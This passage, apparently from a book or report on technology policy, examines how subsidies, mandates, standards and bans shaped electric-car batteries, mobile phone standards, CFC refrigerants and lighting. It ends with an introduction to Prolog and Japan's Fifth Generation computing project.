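Unlike early battery cars, fuel-cell cars can refuel in minutes and travel a long way on one tank. But they need hydrogen stations, and companies have little reason to build those until there are cars to use them. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, large carmakers told CARB that they needed more time to make either kind of car cheaper, and complained that energy companies and governments had failed to build the stations. Battery cars had a similar problem on long journeys, but their owners could charge them at home from the existing electricity supply.

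Worldwide, carmakers have never sold more than a few tens of thousands of fuel-cell cars in a year. They sold more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). About 13 million of these (65%) ran on batteries alone. The rest were plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

Fuel-cell cars lost to battery cars even where the rules treated them alike. Britain sets carmakers a quota for zero-emission cars and counts both types equally towards it. In 2025 battery cars made up 23% of new cars in Britain. Norway aimed for every new car sold in 2025 to have zero emissions, and about 97% were electric, nearly all of them powered by batteries alone.

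Batteries therefore dominate among zero-emission cars, but three-quarters of new cars worldwide still aren't plug-in models. Plug-in models make up almost 55% of new cars in China but only about 10% in the United States.

### A battery developed for electronics

In 1991, the year after California adopted its mandate, Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries. The demand came from makers of portable electronics, not from car policy. They wanted a light rechargeable battery and would pay far more per unit of stored energy than car buyers could. Portable electronics were a high-paying niche market for lithium-ion, as satellites and calculators were for solar cells.

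Carmakers borrowed even the shapes of their batteries from this industry. Sony used cylindrical cells because manufacturers already knew how to make alkaline batteries in that form. The first cars with lithium-ion batteries, Nissan's Prairie Joy of 1997 and Altra of 1998, used cylindrical cells, and so did Tesla's Roadster of 2008. South Korean producers grew as smartphones spread and chose flat pouch cells, which fit into thin devices. The Nissan Leaf, which went on sale in 2010 and became the first electric car to pass 100,000 sales, used pouch cells. According to the IEA, these early choices still influence which cells carmakers in each region use.

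Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, measured how quickly the batteries became cheaper. Earlier studies had disagreed widely, with learning rates anywhere from 14% to 30%, so the two researchers assembled longer and more complete series of prices and output. They estimate that the price of a lithium-ion cell has fallen by about 97% since 1991. Their other results are:

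| Measure | All cells | Cylindrical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in price per unit of energy stored, 1992–2016 | 13% | 13% |
| Learning rate | 20% | 24% |
| Learning rate when lighter, more compact cells also count as progress | 27% | 31% |

If the price of lithium-ion cells fell by a steady 13% a year, it would have dropped about 90% between 1992 and 2010, when Nissan launched the Leaf. Car subsidies and mandates can't have caused much of that fall, because carmakers bought so few of the cells before then. Batteries would probably have beaten fuel cells even with much less help from car policy, since fuel cells had no comparable consumer market to bring their price down.

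Ziegler and Trancik also found that the price fell by 40% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. Output and patents grew together, so neither rate shows what brought the price down. A later study by Trancik's group examined the causes directly and found that learning by doing could account for only about 2% of the fall, according to pv magazine's *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries* (2021). Many of the most important research results came long after the batteries first went on sale.

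### What subsidies added

Car subsidies became more important after 2010. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studied how much they helped between 2013 and 2020, using sales in 13 countries that accounted for about 95% of the world's electric cars. The data include each model's price, the subsidy its buyers received and the company that made its battery.

Battery costs are trade secrets, so the researchers worked backwards from the price of the car:

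Car price = battery cost + cost of the rest of the car + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

They estimated the carmaker's markup from how strongly buyers reacted to prices, and the battery maker's markup from a model of bargaining between the two companies. They estimated the cost of the rest of the car from features such as its size and power, and took the remainder as the cost of the battery.

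The next difficulty was that an efficient battery maker sells more, so its low costs may be the cause of its experience, not the result. To get around this, the study used differences in subsidies. Suppose two battery makers are equally efficient, but one happens to supply cars in a country that has just raised its subsidy. That maker will gain experience faster for a reason unrelated to its own costs. If its costs then fall faster too, experience is the likely cause.

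Barwick and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 7.5% in the first version of their study, from January 2025, and later revised it to 9.2%. Both figures are well below the 20% in Ziegler and Trancik's data, mainly because they exclude savings from larger factories, cheaper materials and progress across the whole industry. In the first version, the simplest calculation gave about 13%, and accounting for these factors lowered it to 7.5%.

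According to the revised figures in SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, learning by doing explains 42% of the fall in battery costs and technical progress across the industry explains another 34%. Trancik's group attributed only 2% to learning by doing, but the two studies measured different things. Trancik's group sorted improvements by the kind of work that produced them, while Barwick's team counted any saving that followed from a company's own output, however it was achieved. The studies also cover different periods, and for most of the time since 1991, large-scale production of car batteries had barely begun.

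Barwick's team then simulated sales with and without subsidies, and with and without learning. The revised results, compared with a world that had neither, are:

| Scenario | Extra electric cars sold, 2013–2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies only | 0.83 million | 27.9% |
| Learning only | 2.83 million | 95% |
| Subsidies and learning | 6.06 million | 204% |

The combined effect is much larger than the sum of the other two because subsidised sales make later batteries cheaper, which increases car sales further. The figures imply that carmakers would have sold about 5.8 million electric cars without subsidies and about 9 million with them, so subsidies accounted for roughly a third of sales.

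That share may be too low. The model assumes that technical progress across the industry would have continued at the same pace without subsidies, although a smaller market would have given companies less reason to invest in research. It also starts in 2013, so it doesn't count what earlier policies had already achieved.

### How China's subsidy favoured nickel

The two main kinds of lithium-ion battery differ in the material of the cathode, the electrode that lithium ions enter when the battery powers the car. Nickel-based cathodes usually combine nickel with manganese and cobalt. They store more energy per kilogram than lithium iron phosphate cathodes, so a car can go further on a battery of the same weight. Lithium iron phosphate is cheaper, contains no nickel or cobalt, and stays stable at higher temperatures.

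China began to subsidise electric vehicles in 2009. Iron phosphate was the main battery chemistry there at first, and before 2017 all the bestselling models of BYD, which makes cars and batteries, used it. The government once favoured iron phosphate directly in electric buses, which then made up nearly half of the market. According to the research firm Guidehouse Insights, after six reported fires in one year in vehicles with nickel-based batteries, the government stopped subsidising buses with those batteries but kept subsidising buses with iron phosphate ones.

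In 2016 the government announced rules with the opposite effect, for the first time setting a minimum energy density (energy stored per kilogram of battery) and paying more for batteries that exceeded it, according to 42HOW's *The new energy vehicle subsidy policy is coming to an end*. The trade outlet says the aim was to open up the passenger car market, where buyers cared a lot about range.

ICCT's *China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019), from the International Council on Clean Transportation, sets out the formula for a battery car:

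Subsidy = base amount × density multiplier × efficiency multiplier × ownership multiplier

The base amount in 2019 was the smaller of two sums. One depended on range: 18,000 yuan for a car that could travel 250 to 400 km on a charge, and 25,000 yuan for one that could go further. The other was 550 yuan for each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity. The ownership multiplier was 1 for private cars and 0.7 for others. The density multiplier was as follows:

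| Energy density (Wh/kg) | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 to 120 | 0.6 | No subsidy |
| 120 to 125 | 1.0 | No subsidy |
| 125 to 140 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 140 to 160 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 160 or more | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The Roewe eRX5, a popular model, had a range of 320 km, a 48 kWh battery and an energy density of 135 Wh/kg. Its range qualified it for 18,000 yuan and its battery capacity for 26,400, and the lower figure became the base amount. Multiplying that by 0.8 for energy density and 1 for efficiency gave a subsidy of 14,400 yuan for a private buyer. (The ICCT gives 14,440, apparently an error.) The same car had qualified for 49,500 yuan under the 2018 rules.

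The formula strongly favoured nickel without specifying it. In 2018, a private car with a range of 350 km and average efficiency qualified for 27,000 yuan if its battery had an energy density of 115 Wh/kg, and 54,000 yuan if it had 160. A denser battery could also increase the subsidy by moving the car into a higher range band at the same weight. The base amount that year rose from 15,000 yuan for a range of 150 km to 50,000 yuan for 400 km.

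Nickel-based batteries made up 22.8% of the capacity installed in Chinese electric vehicles in 2016, 43.5% in 2017 and 54.1% in the first nine months of 2018. *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the change to the subsidy. Part of the change happened because passenger cars were replacing buses as the largest part of the market, and China allowed nickel-based batteries only in cars. But carmakers also switched to nickel-based batteries in their cars, which is hard to explain without the subsidy because those batteries were more expensive and more likely to catch fire.

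### A list of approved battery makers

From January 2016 to June 2019, China also limited the subsidy to cars whose batteries came from companies on a government list, and every company on the list was Chinese. The subsidy could equal 40% of an electric car's price, so a model that did not qualify could hardly compete, according to the commodity news service Argus.

South Korean companies had invested in China expecting their business there to grow. LG Chem had formed a joint venture with two state-owned Chinese companies in 2014 and hoped for $1 billion of revenue by 2020. Samsung planned to invest $600 million. But Chinese regulators could approve a car with a Korean battery for sale and still refuse it the subsidy, as they did with five models made by customers of LG Chem and Samsung SDI.

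Barwick and colleagues found that the share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. BYD and CATL, the two largest companies on the list, gained experience quickly. They estimate that in 2014 the leading Chinese companies' batteries cost about $750 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $650 in South Korea and $550 in Japan. The Chinese companies caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and with the Japanese by 2020. Outside China, the share of electric models with Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020.

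Chinese car buyers paid for this through higher prices, and the revised study puts the loss to other countries at $7.64 billion. It also finds that if China had introduced the list five years later, its consumers would have lost more than its battery makers gained, because by then those companies had less left to learn.

China abolished the list in June 2019 (Li, 2019, *China abolishes list of battery makers for electric cars*). In early 2020 it began to subsidise a Tesla with LG Chem batteries and another car with Samsung batteries (Asia Business Daily, *China Includes Two Electric Vehicle Models Equipped with Korean Company Batteries*). Chinese companies kept growing without the list, and in 2025 they supplied almost 75% of the batteries in the world's new electric cars, according to the IEA.

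China subsidised electric car buyers only if the car's battery was Chinese, which kept the manufacturing at home, as Germany had failed to do with solar panels. Barwick and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the economic gains from China's car subsidies stayed in the country. The United States and Canada kept 49% of the gains from American subsidies, and Japanese and South Korean battery makers received 28%.

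### The return of iron phosphate

The extra subsidy for dense batteries shrank quickly after 2018. For a private car with a range of 350 km, the difference in subsidy between the highest and lowest qualifying density multipliers fell from 27,000 yuan in 2018 to 3,600 in 2019. The government then cut subsidies by 10% in 2020, 20% in 2021 and 30% in 2022, each time from the previous year's level, according to China Justice Observer, a legal website. By 2022 the difference was about 1,800 yuan.

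The minimum density also became easier to reach. SMM's *High-nickel ternary batteries demand growth pressured by 2019 NEVs subsidy policy* (2019) reported that the new minimum of 125 Wh/kg was lower than the market had expected, which might reduce demand for high-nickel batteries. The government left the minimum unchanged in 2020. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to build cells directly into the battery pack without the usual modules, which saves weight and space. The IEA considers this particularly important to the success of iron phosphate in cars. The density rules may have encouraged this work, since they gave makers of iron phosphate batteries a strong reason to catch up.

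In June 2020, Tesla received approval to build its Model 3 in China with iron phosphate batteries (Holzinger and Rong, *As China prepares to lift its BEV subsidies*, 2020). Iron phosphate had overtaken nickel again by the time the purchase subsidy was ending. It made up about 75% of the battery capacity installed in Chinese electric vehicles in 2024 and 81.2% in 2025, based on figures in CnEVPost's *China EV battery installations rise 40.4% to 769.7 GWh in 2025* (2026).

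Chinese carmakers seem to have used nickel-based batteries mainly while the government paid them to, even though CSIS thought in 2018 that the subsidies were establishing nickel as their first choice. A subsidy can give a design most of the market without making it cheap enough to keep that share. In 2025, iron phosphate packs cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based ones, although part of that difference comes from batteries for power grids, which don't need to be as light as car batteries.

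The subsidy had some success. It was meant to produce cars with a longer range, and it pushed Chinese companies to learn to make nickel-based batteries, which they had been slow to do. But the government could have paid for range alone and left the choice of battery to the carmakers, instead of also paying for energy density, which rewarded one way of achieving that range.

The worldwide figures, all from the IEA, show how fast the change was:

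| Year | Iron phosphate's share of electric-vehicle batteries worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% |
| 2023 | 40% |
| 2024 | Nearly 50% |
| 2025 | Over 55% |

Most of this growth took place in China. Outside China, almost 80% of electric vehicle batteries still contained nickel in 2025. Iron phosphate had just over 10% of the market in the European Union, and its already small share in the United States almost halved that year. The IEA attributes the US fall to higher tariffs on Chinese imports and to the tax credit's rules on where battery materials came from. These rules were aimed at China, but since China makes nearly all iron phosphate batteries, they also favoured nickel.

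Sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium, are the newest alternative. The first car to use one appeared in China in late 2023, and CATL and BYD are now scaling up production. The best sodium-ion cells store 175 Wh/kg, compared with 205 for iron phosphate and 265 for nickel-based cells. An average SUV can travel up to 350 km on a sodium-ion battery and 400 to 600 km on a lithium-ion one.

Sodium-ion batteries do have one clear advantage, which is that the latest ones keep about 90% of their capacity at −40°C. That might win them early customers in cold places, and they might also suit scooters, forklifts and small city cars, which don't need a long range. They would become more attractive if lithium stayed expensive. Its price more than doubled in the year to early 2026, though it was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. For now, factories can make only about 1% as many sodium-ion cells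 as lithium-ion ones, and the projects announced for 2030 would raise that to about 7%.

### When governments withdrew support

The United States ended its tax credits for electric cars after September 2025. Sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier, after rising by almost 15% over the first nine months, according to the IEA. Some buyers had hurried to get the credit, so the fall exaggerates the lasting effect, but sales were still weak in the first half of 2026. Congress had also removed the penalties for breaking fuel-economy standards, which gave carmakers less reason to sell electric cars.

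Other countries had similar falls. Canada's federal rebate ended at the start of 2025, and the electric share of new cars dropped from nearly 17% in 2024 to 11%. New Zealand removed its Clean Car Discount, and electric car sales fell by 70% in 2024. Sales stabilised the next year but did not recover.

In China, by contrast, the electric share of new cars rose from 34% in 2023 to almost 55% in 2025, even though the national purchase subsidy ended at the end of 2022. Electric cars remained exempt from purchase tax. From 2024 the government also paid people 20,000 yuan to replace an old car with an electric one, only 5,000 yuan more than it paid for a conventional replacement. When several cities paused these payments in July 2025, electric car sales fell by 10% from the month before.

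Prices probably explain much of the difference. Nearly 70% of the battery cars sold in China in 2025 cost less than comparable petrol cars before any subsidy, up from about 50% in 2021. In the United States, fewer than a fifth of electric models had a starting price below what the median buyer paid for a conventional car. As in Arthur's model, ending a subsidy does much less damage once most buyers would choose the favoured design without it. China had largely reached that point, while the United States, Canada and New Zealand had not.

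The trend in 2026 is less clear because fuel prices have been unstable since war broke out in the Middle East. Worldwide, electric car sales fell by about 8% in the first quarter from a year earlier, according to Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026* (2026). They then rose sharply, reaching records in 50 countries in the second quarter, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). The IEA expects electric car sales in China to stagnate this year, mainly because people are buying fewer cars of any kind, but it still expects the electric share of car sales there to pass 60% for the first time.

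In December 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the European Union's mandate that new cars emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The more flexible terms include a 90% cut instead of 100%. The proposal has had no visible effect on sales so far. European carmakers still have to meet a nearer target, a 15% cut from 2021 levels, which took effect in 2025. Electric car sales in Europe rose by more than 30% that year. A weaker 2035 target is more likely to affect which engines carmakers develop over the next few years, as California's postponed quotas may have done in the 1990s.

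## Standards and bans: mobile phones, refrigerants and lamps

California's vehicle mandate set a quota for clean cars but left petrol cars on sale. Other rules go further and restrict which designs anyone may sell. In 1987 Europe reserved radio spectrum for a single kind of digital mobile phone network. In the same year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to a ban on the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 2012, American law barred light bulbs that used too much electricity for the light they gave. Only the phone rule specified the winning design, while the treaty and the lamp law ruled out certain technologies without choosing their replacements.

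### Europe's single phone standard

In the 1980s most western European countries had their own analogue mobile network, and a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) traces the remedy to 1982, when CEPT, an association of national telecommunications authorities, decided to develop a common digital standard, which became GSM. In 1987 network operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy it, and *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve frequencies for it. Mobile networks need spectrum, so control of the licences was enough to keep other digital systems out.

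The United States had imposed a single standard for analogue phones in the early 1980s, and American phones already worked across the country. It did not set one for digital phones. From December 1994, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, auctioned new licences and let the winners use any technology. At one point, four digital systems had almost nationwide coverage.

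GSM and its main American rival, CDMA (code-division multiple access), differ in how phones share the airwaves. In GSM, eight phones share one radio channel and take turns sending short bursts of digital speech. In CDMA, which the Californian company Qualcomm developed for mobile phones, all the phones in a much wider channel transmit at once, and the base station separates their signals mathematically.

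Each CDMA phone multiplies each bit it sends by its own code. Suppose phone A has the code (1, 1), phone B has the code (1, −1), and every bit is either +1 or −1. To send +1, A transmits (1, 1). To send −1, B transmits (−1, 1). The base station receives the sum, (0, 2). It recovers A's bit by multiplying the sum by A's code term by term and averaging the results: (0×1 + 2×1)/2 = +1. With B's code, it gets (0×1 + 2×(−1))/2 = −1. Real codes are much longer and don't cancel perfectly, so each extra phone adds a little noise for all the others.

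CDMA can usually fit more calls than GSM into the same spectrum, according to *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009). This is partly because a phone transmits very little while its owner is listening, which leaves room for other calls, and partly because neighbouring masts can use the same frequencies. But the network has to adjust every phone's power constantly, or phones near the mast would drown out those further away.

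### What the single standard gained

By the end of 1993, GSM had more than a million users in Europe. By the time the FCC finished its first auction of digital licences in March 1995, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. Cabral and Kretschmer report in *Standards battles and public policy* that mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe than in the United States, that prices were roughly comparable, and that European phones were clearly easier to use away from home. The large European market also made GSM equipment cheap, which helped GSM become the leading digital system worldwide.

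The single standard does not explain all of this. The United States started late mainly because it released no new spectrum for mobile phones between the early 1980s and 1994, and the satellite and cellular industries were fighting over the frequencies. Americans also had cheap landlines. Gandal and colleagues mention that differences in who paid for incoming calls could also have affected adoption. By the mid-2000s the two markets had similar numbers of users, and Americans could travel with their phones almost as easily as Europeans.

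Compatibility also matters less for phones than one might expect, because the networks are connected and a GSM customer can call a CDMA customer. The increasing returns come from cheaper equipment and from roaming, and neither requires everyone in the world to use the same system. That may be why CDMA survived even though GSM had a head start of several years.

### What it cost in variety

American auctions made spectrum expensive, so operators wanted a technology that carried more traffic on less of it. According to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015), a history of how governments handled the three generations of mobile networks, this is why Verizon, Sprint and others chose Qualcomm's system, which used code division. When European and Japanese companies planned the third generation (3G), which had to carry large amounts of data, they based it on code division too. Otherwise, code division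 might have remained a regional technology.

Europe's rule would have kept CDMA off the air, and an American mandate might have done the same. If the FCC had chosen a digital standard early, as it had for analogue phones, it would probably have chosen one that used time slots, because CDMA was the last of the digital systems to arrive. Open competition in the United States gave this late and unfamiliar design its first large customers. It also let Europe standardise quickly in the 1990s and still adopt the CDMA method later, so a mandate does less harm to a region when another region is trying the alternatives.

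Arriving second did put Europe at a disadvantage, because Qualcomm held the essential patents. European and Japanese manufacturers designed their own variant, WCDMA, partly to gain patents to bargain with. Qualcomm refused to license its technology for a single world standard on those terms. The dispute ended with three approved versions of 3G instead of the one the International Telecommunication Union had planned.

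The European Union then tried to repeat its success by requiring every member state to have at least one WCDMA network in service by the end of 2002. No operator met that date. In January 2003 WCDMA had 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while CDMA2000, the version that existing CDMA networks could easily upgrade to, had almost 32 million. Gandal and colleagues warned that the European policy might prove very costly. Their count came too early to show which standard would become more common. Most of the world's operators used GSM and later moved to WCDMA, which overtook CDMA2000. Fourth-generation networks then replaced code division with another method.

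Cabral and Kretschmer ask what a government should do in such a contest if it knows that one standard suits more people but doesn't know which. They take Arthur's model of arriving buyers and let the government force the next few purchases. A government that cares only about today's users should back the leader, because each new customer then benefits the larger group. One that cares only about future users should back the trailing standard by forcing sales equal to half the gap. If GSM leads by eight sales, for example, the government should force four sales of CDMA. If GSM is better, it will probably still win, and the delay gives the government more time to find out which standard suits more people. This government should also wait to act until the market is about to lock in, because by then it has learned as much as it can. For governments that care about both groups, the model suggests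 that favouring neither standard may be best.

Their advice differs from Arthur's because he assumed a government with a clear favourite, and so told governments to act at once. Europe acted at once without much evidence that time slots were best. That makes sense if governments mainly wanted a working network across a divided continent within a few years, and GSM did serve that aim.

A common standard may also weaken the incentive to improve it. Cabral and Salant model two firms that can each pay for research into a better technology. Let V0 be the value to a firm of having only the old technology, and V1 the value of sharing the new one. If the firms keep separate standards and only one succeeds, they still agree on a standard afterwards, but the inventor bargains for more than V1 (call it W) and the other firm gets less (L). If the rival succeeds with probability q, then, leaving out the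 discount for waiting, a firm gains this much from its own success:

- With a common standard: (1 − q)(V1 − V0)
- With separate standards: (1 − q)(W − V0) + q(V1 − L)

Suppose each firm earns V0 = 10 if neither has the new technology and V1 = 20 if both do. If only one has it, that firm earns W = 22 and its rival earns L = 18. If the rival has a q = 0.5 chance of success, a firm's own success is worth 5 under a common standard and 7 under separate ones. Firms try harder under separate standards because under a common standard they get the new technology anyway if their rival succeeds. This favours separate standards only if incompatibility does little harm in the meantime, which was plausible for phones because the networks were connected. Cabral and Salant also assume that firms share every improvement to a common standard, but Qualcomm's royalties show that they don't always.

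The exclusion lasted until 2009, when an amendment to the 1987 directive of the Council of the European Communities opened the GSM band to 3G and other systems.

### The ban on CFCs

Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because they don't burn and aren't poisonous, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but CFCs had no ready substitute in refrigeration.

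The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 began cautiously and became much stricter:

| Agreement | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, halve them from 1998 | Ten years longer |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, and HCFCs (a substitute) by 2030 | No change for CFCs |
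| Montreal, 2007 | End nearly all HCFCs by 2020 | End nearly all HCFCs by 2030 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs (a later substitute) by 85% by 2036 | Cut HFCs by 80–85% by 2045–47 |

The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total CFCs, weighted by their effect on ozone. A tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8 tonnes. Because the limit applied to the total, a country could choose which uses to give up first. This made cuts cheaper, since spray cans were much easier to change than refrigerators.

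The producers' attitude mattered a great deal. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them unless a law required it. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it supported international limits. Many companies could make CFCs, which were cheap and long out of patent, but few could make the new chemicals. A ban therefore offered the big producers a better business than the one it ended, which most bans don't do.

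Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty and taking over CFC production. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Each country that joined shrank the remaining market, so staying out became less attractive as membership grew. The treaty's drafters created this increasing return on purpose. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members also covered developing countries' extra costs. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

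Countries have ended about 99% of their use of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. There was some cheating. Emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the discovery became public. Without the treaty, manufacturers would have had little reason to change, because CFCs worked well and the harm was spread across everyone.

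The choice of substitutes was less successful. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still contain chlorine, though the most common one does only about 5% as much damage to ozone as the CFCs did. HFCs contain no chlorine, so the treaty did not restrict them at first. But HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, compared with around 10,000 times for the CFC it replaced. HFC-134a became a serious problem mainly because the world was buying so many more air conditioners.

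A better refrigerant was available early, at least for household refrigerators. In 1993 a German company began mass-producing refrigerators that used isobutane, which has almost no effect on ozone or climate, after Greenpeace promoted the idea. Isobutane is flammable, and American regulators did not allow it in new household refrigerators until 2011. Meanwhile, much of the world's industry built factories for HFCs. Car makers have since moved to a newer fluorine chemical that has very little warming effect but breaks down into an acid that persists in water. Each substitute complied with the rule in force at the time but had a fault that the rule did not cover.

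### Lamps without a named successor

An ordinary incandescent bulb heats a wire until it glows, and wastes about 90% of its electricity as heat. When governments began to act against these bulbs, most people expected the compact fluorescent lamp (CFL) to replace them. *Light Bulbs and Bright Ideas?*, a 2008 political science paper, called CFLs the primary replacement. Brown, in *A Revolution in Lighting Technology*, recommended them because they used 75% less electricity. American utilities spent $252 million promoting CFLs in 2010, according to J-PAL, a research network that studies social policy.

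The American law of 2007 set a minimum efficiency for bulbs rather than requiring CFLs. The standard applied to 100-watt bulbs from January 2012, 75-watt bulbs from 2013, and 60-watt and 40-watt bulbs from 2014. New bulbs had to use 25 to 30% less energy for the same light, and about 70% less from 2020, according to Science News' *Sun is setting on incandescent era*.

No ordinary incandescent could meet even the first limit, but halogen bulbs, an improved type that also heats a wire, could. Most halogens on sale met the minimum exactly. According to Armitage (2022), *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, incandescents had 60 to 70% of the market before the rules, and halogens had 40 to 50% by 2015. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules, says CFLs peaked in 2014. LEDs (light-emitting diodes), which nobody sold as general household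 bulbs in 2010, had about 35% of the market by 2018.

The rules removed incandescent bulbs from the market, but they didn't make LEDs cheap. The median price of an LED bulb fell by about $3.25 a year, which Armitage attributes largely to developments outside the lighting market. Manufacturers were making LEDs for television and phone screens, semiconductor production generally was getting cheaper, and Chinese industrial policy had made it easier for new producers to start. Utility subsidies of $7 to $10 a bulb further lowered the price for buyers. Halogens remained legal throughout, so no rule forced anyone to buy an LED.

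Armitage goes further and finds that the early rules slowed the adoption of LEDs. Her model of household demand, built from sales in 852 American counties between 2010 and 2018, assumes that people buy a new bulb when an old one fails. A halogen lasts about 2,000 hours, against 1,200 for an incandescent, and a CFL lasts several thousand. Anyone who bought one in 2012 might not need another bulb for years, and those who bought CFLs were often the people most willing to buy an LED later. In the model, the real timetable reduced LED sales over the period by roughly a third compared with one in which the first limits began in 2018 (the paper's figures range from 29% to 36%). Keeping a $1 subsidy for CFLs until 2018, instead of ending it after 2012, reduced LED sales by about a fifth.

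The early rules were still worth having. Average climate damage per hour of light was lowest when the limits began in 2012, though only 2.5% lower than with a 2018 start. The best time to end CFL subsidies was after 2014, but most programmes ran longer. These results assume that the rules did not affect when LEDs arrived or how quickly they became cheaper. That may understate what the law achieved, because manufacturers knew from 2007 that halogens were due to be phased out in 2020, and so had a reason to invest in better lamps.

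American bulb sales in 2020 help to separate the effect of cost from that of regulation, because the Trump administration had blocked the second limit in 2019 and cheap LEDs had to compete with halogens for a few more years. LEDs did well, and Ikea had sold nothing else since 2015. But incandescent and halogen bulbs still made up about 30% of sales in 2020, according to ACEEE's *US Light Bulb Standards Will Cut Utility Bills and Climate Emissions* (2022), and most large retailers still stocked them. The government restored the limit in 2022 and required full compliance from August 2023, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Energy efficiency standards for light bulbs* (2024). Falling costs had already given LEDs most of the market, so regulation only had to deal with the remaining sales.

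Whether buyers needed a ban is disputed. In *The Lightbulb Paradox*, Allcott and Taubinsky ran two randomised experiments to see how people choose bulbs when they know the running costs. They concluded that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may do some good, but that ignorance and inattention alone do not justify banning incandescents. A ban would therefore need another justification, such as reducing pollution.

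### Rules for designs and rules for performance

| | Mobile phones | Refrigerants | Lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule specified | One design | A list of banned substances | A minimum efficiency |
| Regulators had to know | Which design would do | Which substances did harm | How much saving to demand |
| First to gain | GSM | HCFCs and HFCs | Halogens |
| Later correction | Band opened to other systems, 2009 | Limits on HCFCs from 1992 and HFCs from 2016 | Stricter minimum, enforced from 2023 |

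The lamp rule depended least on predicting which technology would replace the incumbent. Congress did not have to foresee the LED in 2007, and if it had ordered everyone to buy CFLs, it would have held back a better lamp. But it still had to choose how much energy lamps had to save, and that choice influenced which design won. The halogen, an improved version of the incumbent, could meet a requirement of 25 to 30%. A 70% requirement would have excluded it from the start, when the main alternative was the CFL.

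A performance rule also covers only what it measures. The refrigerant industry replaced CFCs with chemicals that were safe for ozone but bad for the climate, because the rule covered only ozone. Adding more measures helps if regulators know which harms to look for and can test for them. A lamp's light per watt, for example, is easy to test in a laboratory.

No performance rule could have made phones work across networks as the GSM rule did. Two networks can be equally efficient and still be incompatible with each other's handsets, so a government that wants one phone to work everywhere has to get everyone to agree on a design. The argument for naming a design is strongest where most of the benefit comes from everyone using the same one, and it is weak where the benefit comes from quality.

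All three rules needed correcting, and some were easier to correct than others. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, which helped them move the CFC phase-out up to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify, and limits on HFCs did not take effect until 2019. The American lamp law included its second step from the beginning, but one administration delayed it for years.

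## Research programmes that commit to one design: Japan's Fifth Generation and others

Regulators usually write rules for designs that already exist. A ministry that builds a research programme around one design has to choose much earlier, often before anyone has a working example, and may wait ten years to learn whether it chose well. Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known case in computing.

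### Programming in logic

In most programming languages, a program is a list of steps for the machine to carry out in order. A logic program consists of facts and rules instead. Here is a complete one in Prolog, a logic programming language that dates from 1972:

```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, carla).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Anna is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Carla. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Typing `grandparent(anna, Who)` returns Carla, and typing `grandparent(Who, carla)` returns Anna, although the programmer never explained how to search in either direction.

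To answer the first question, Prolog applies the rule, which turns the question into two smaller ones, and then finds a fact that answers each, making three logical inferences in all. If a choice fails, Prolog goes back and tries the next possibility, a process called backtracking. Engineers measured the speed of machines for this kind of work in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

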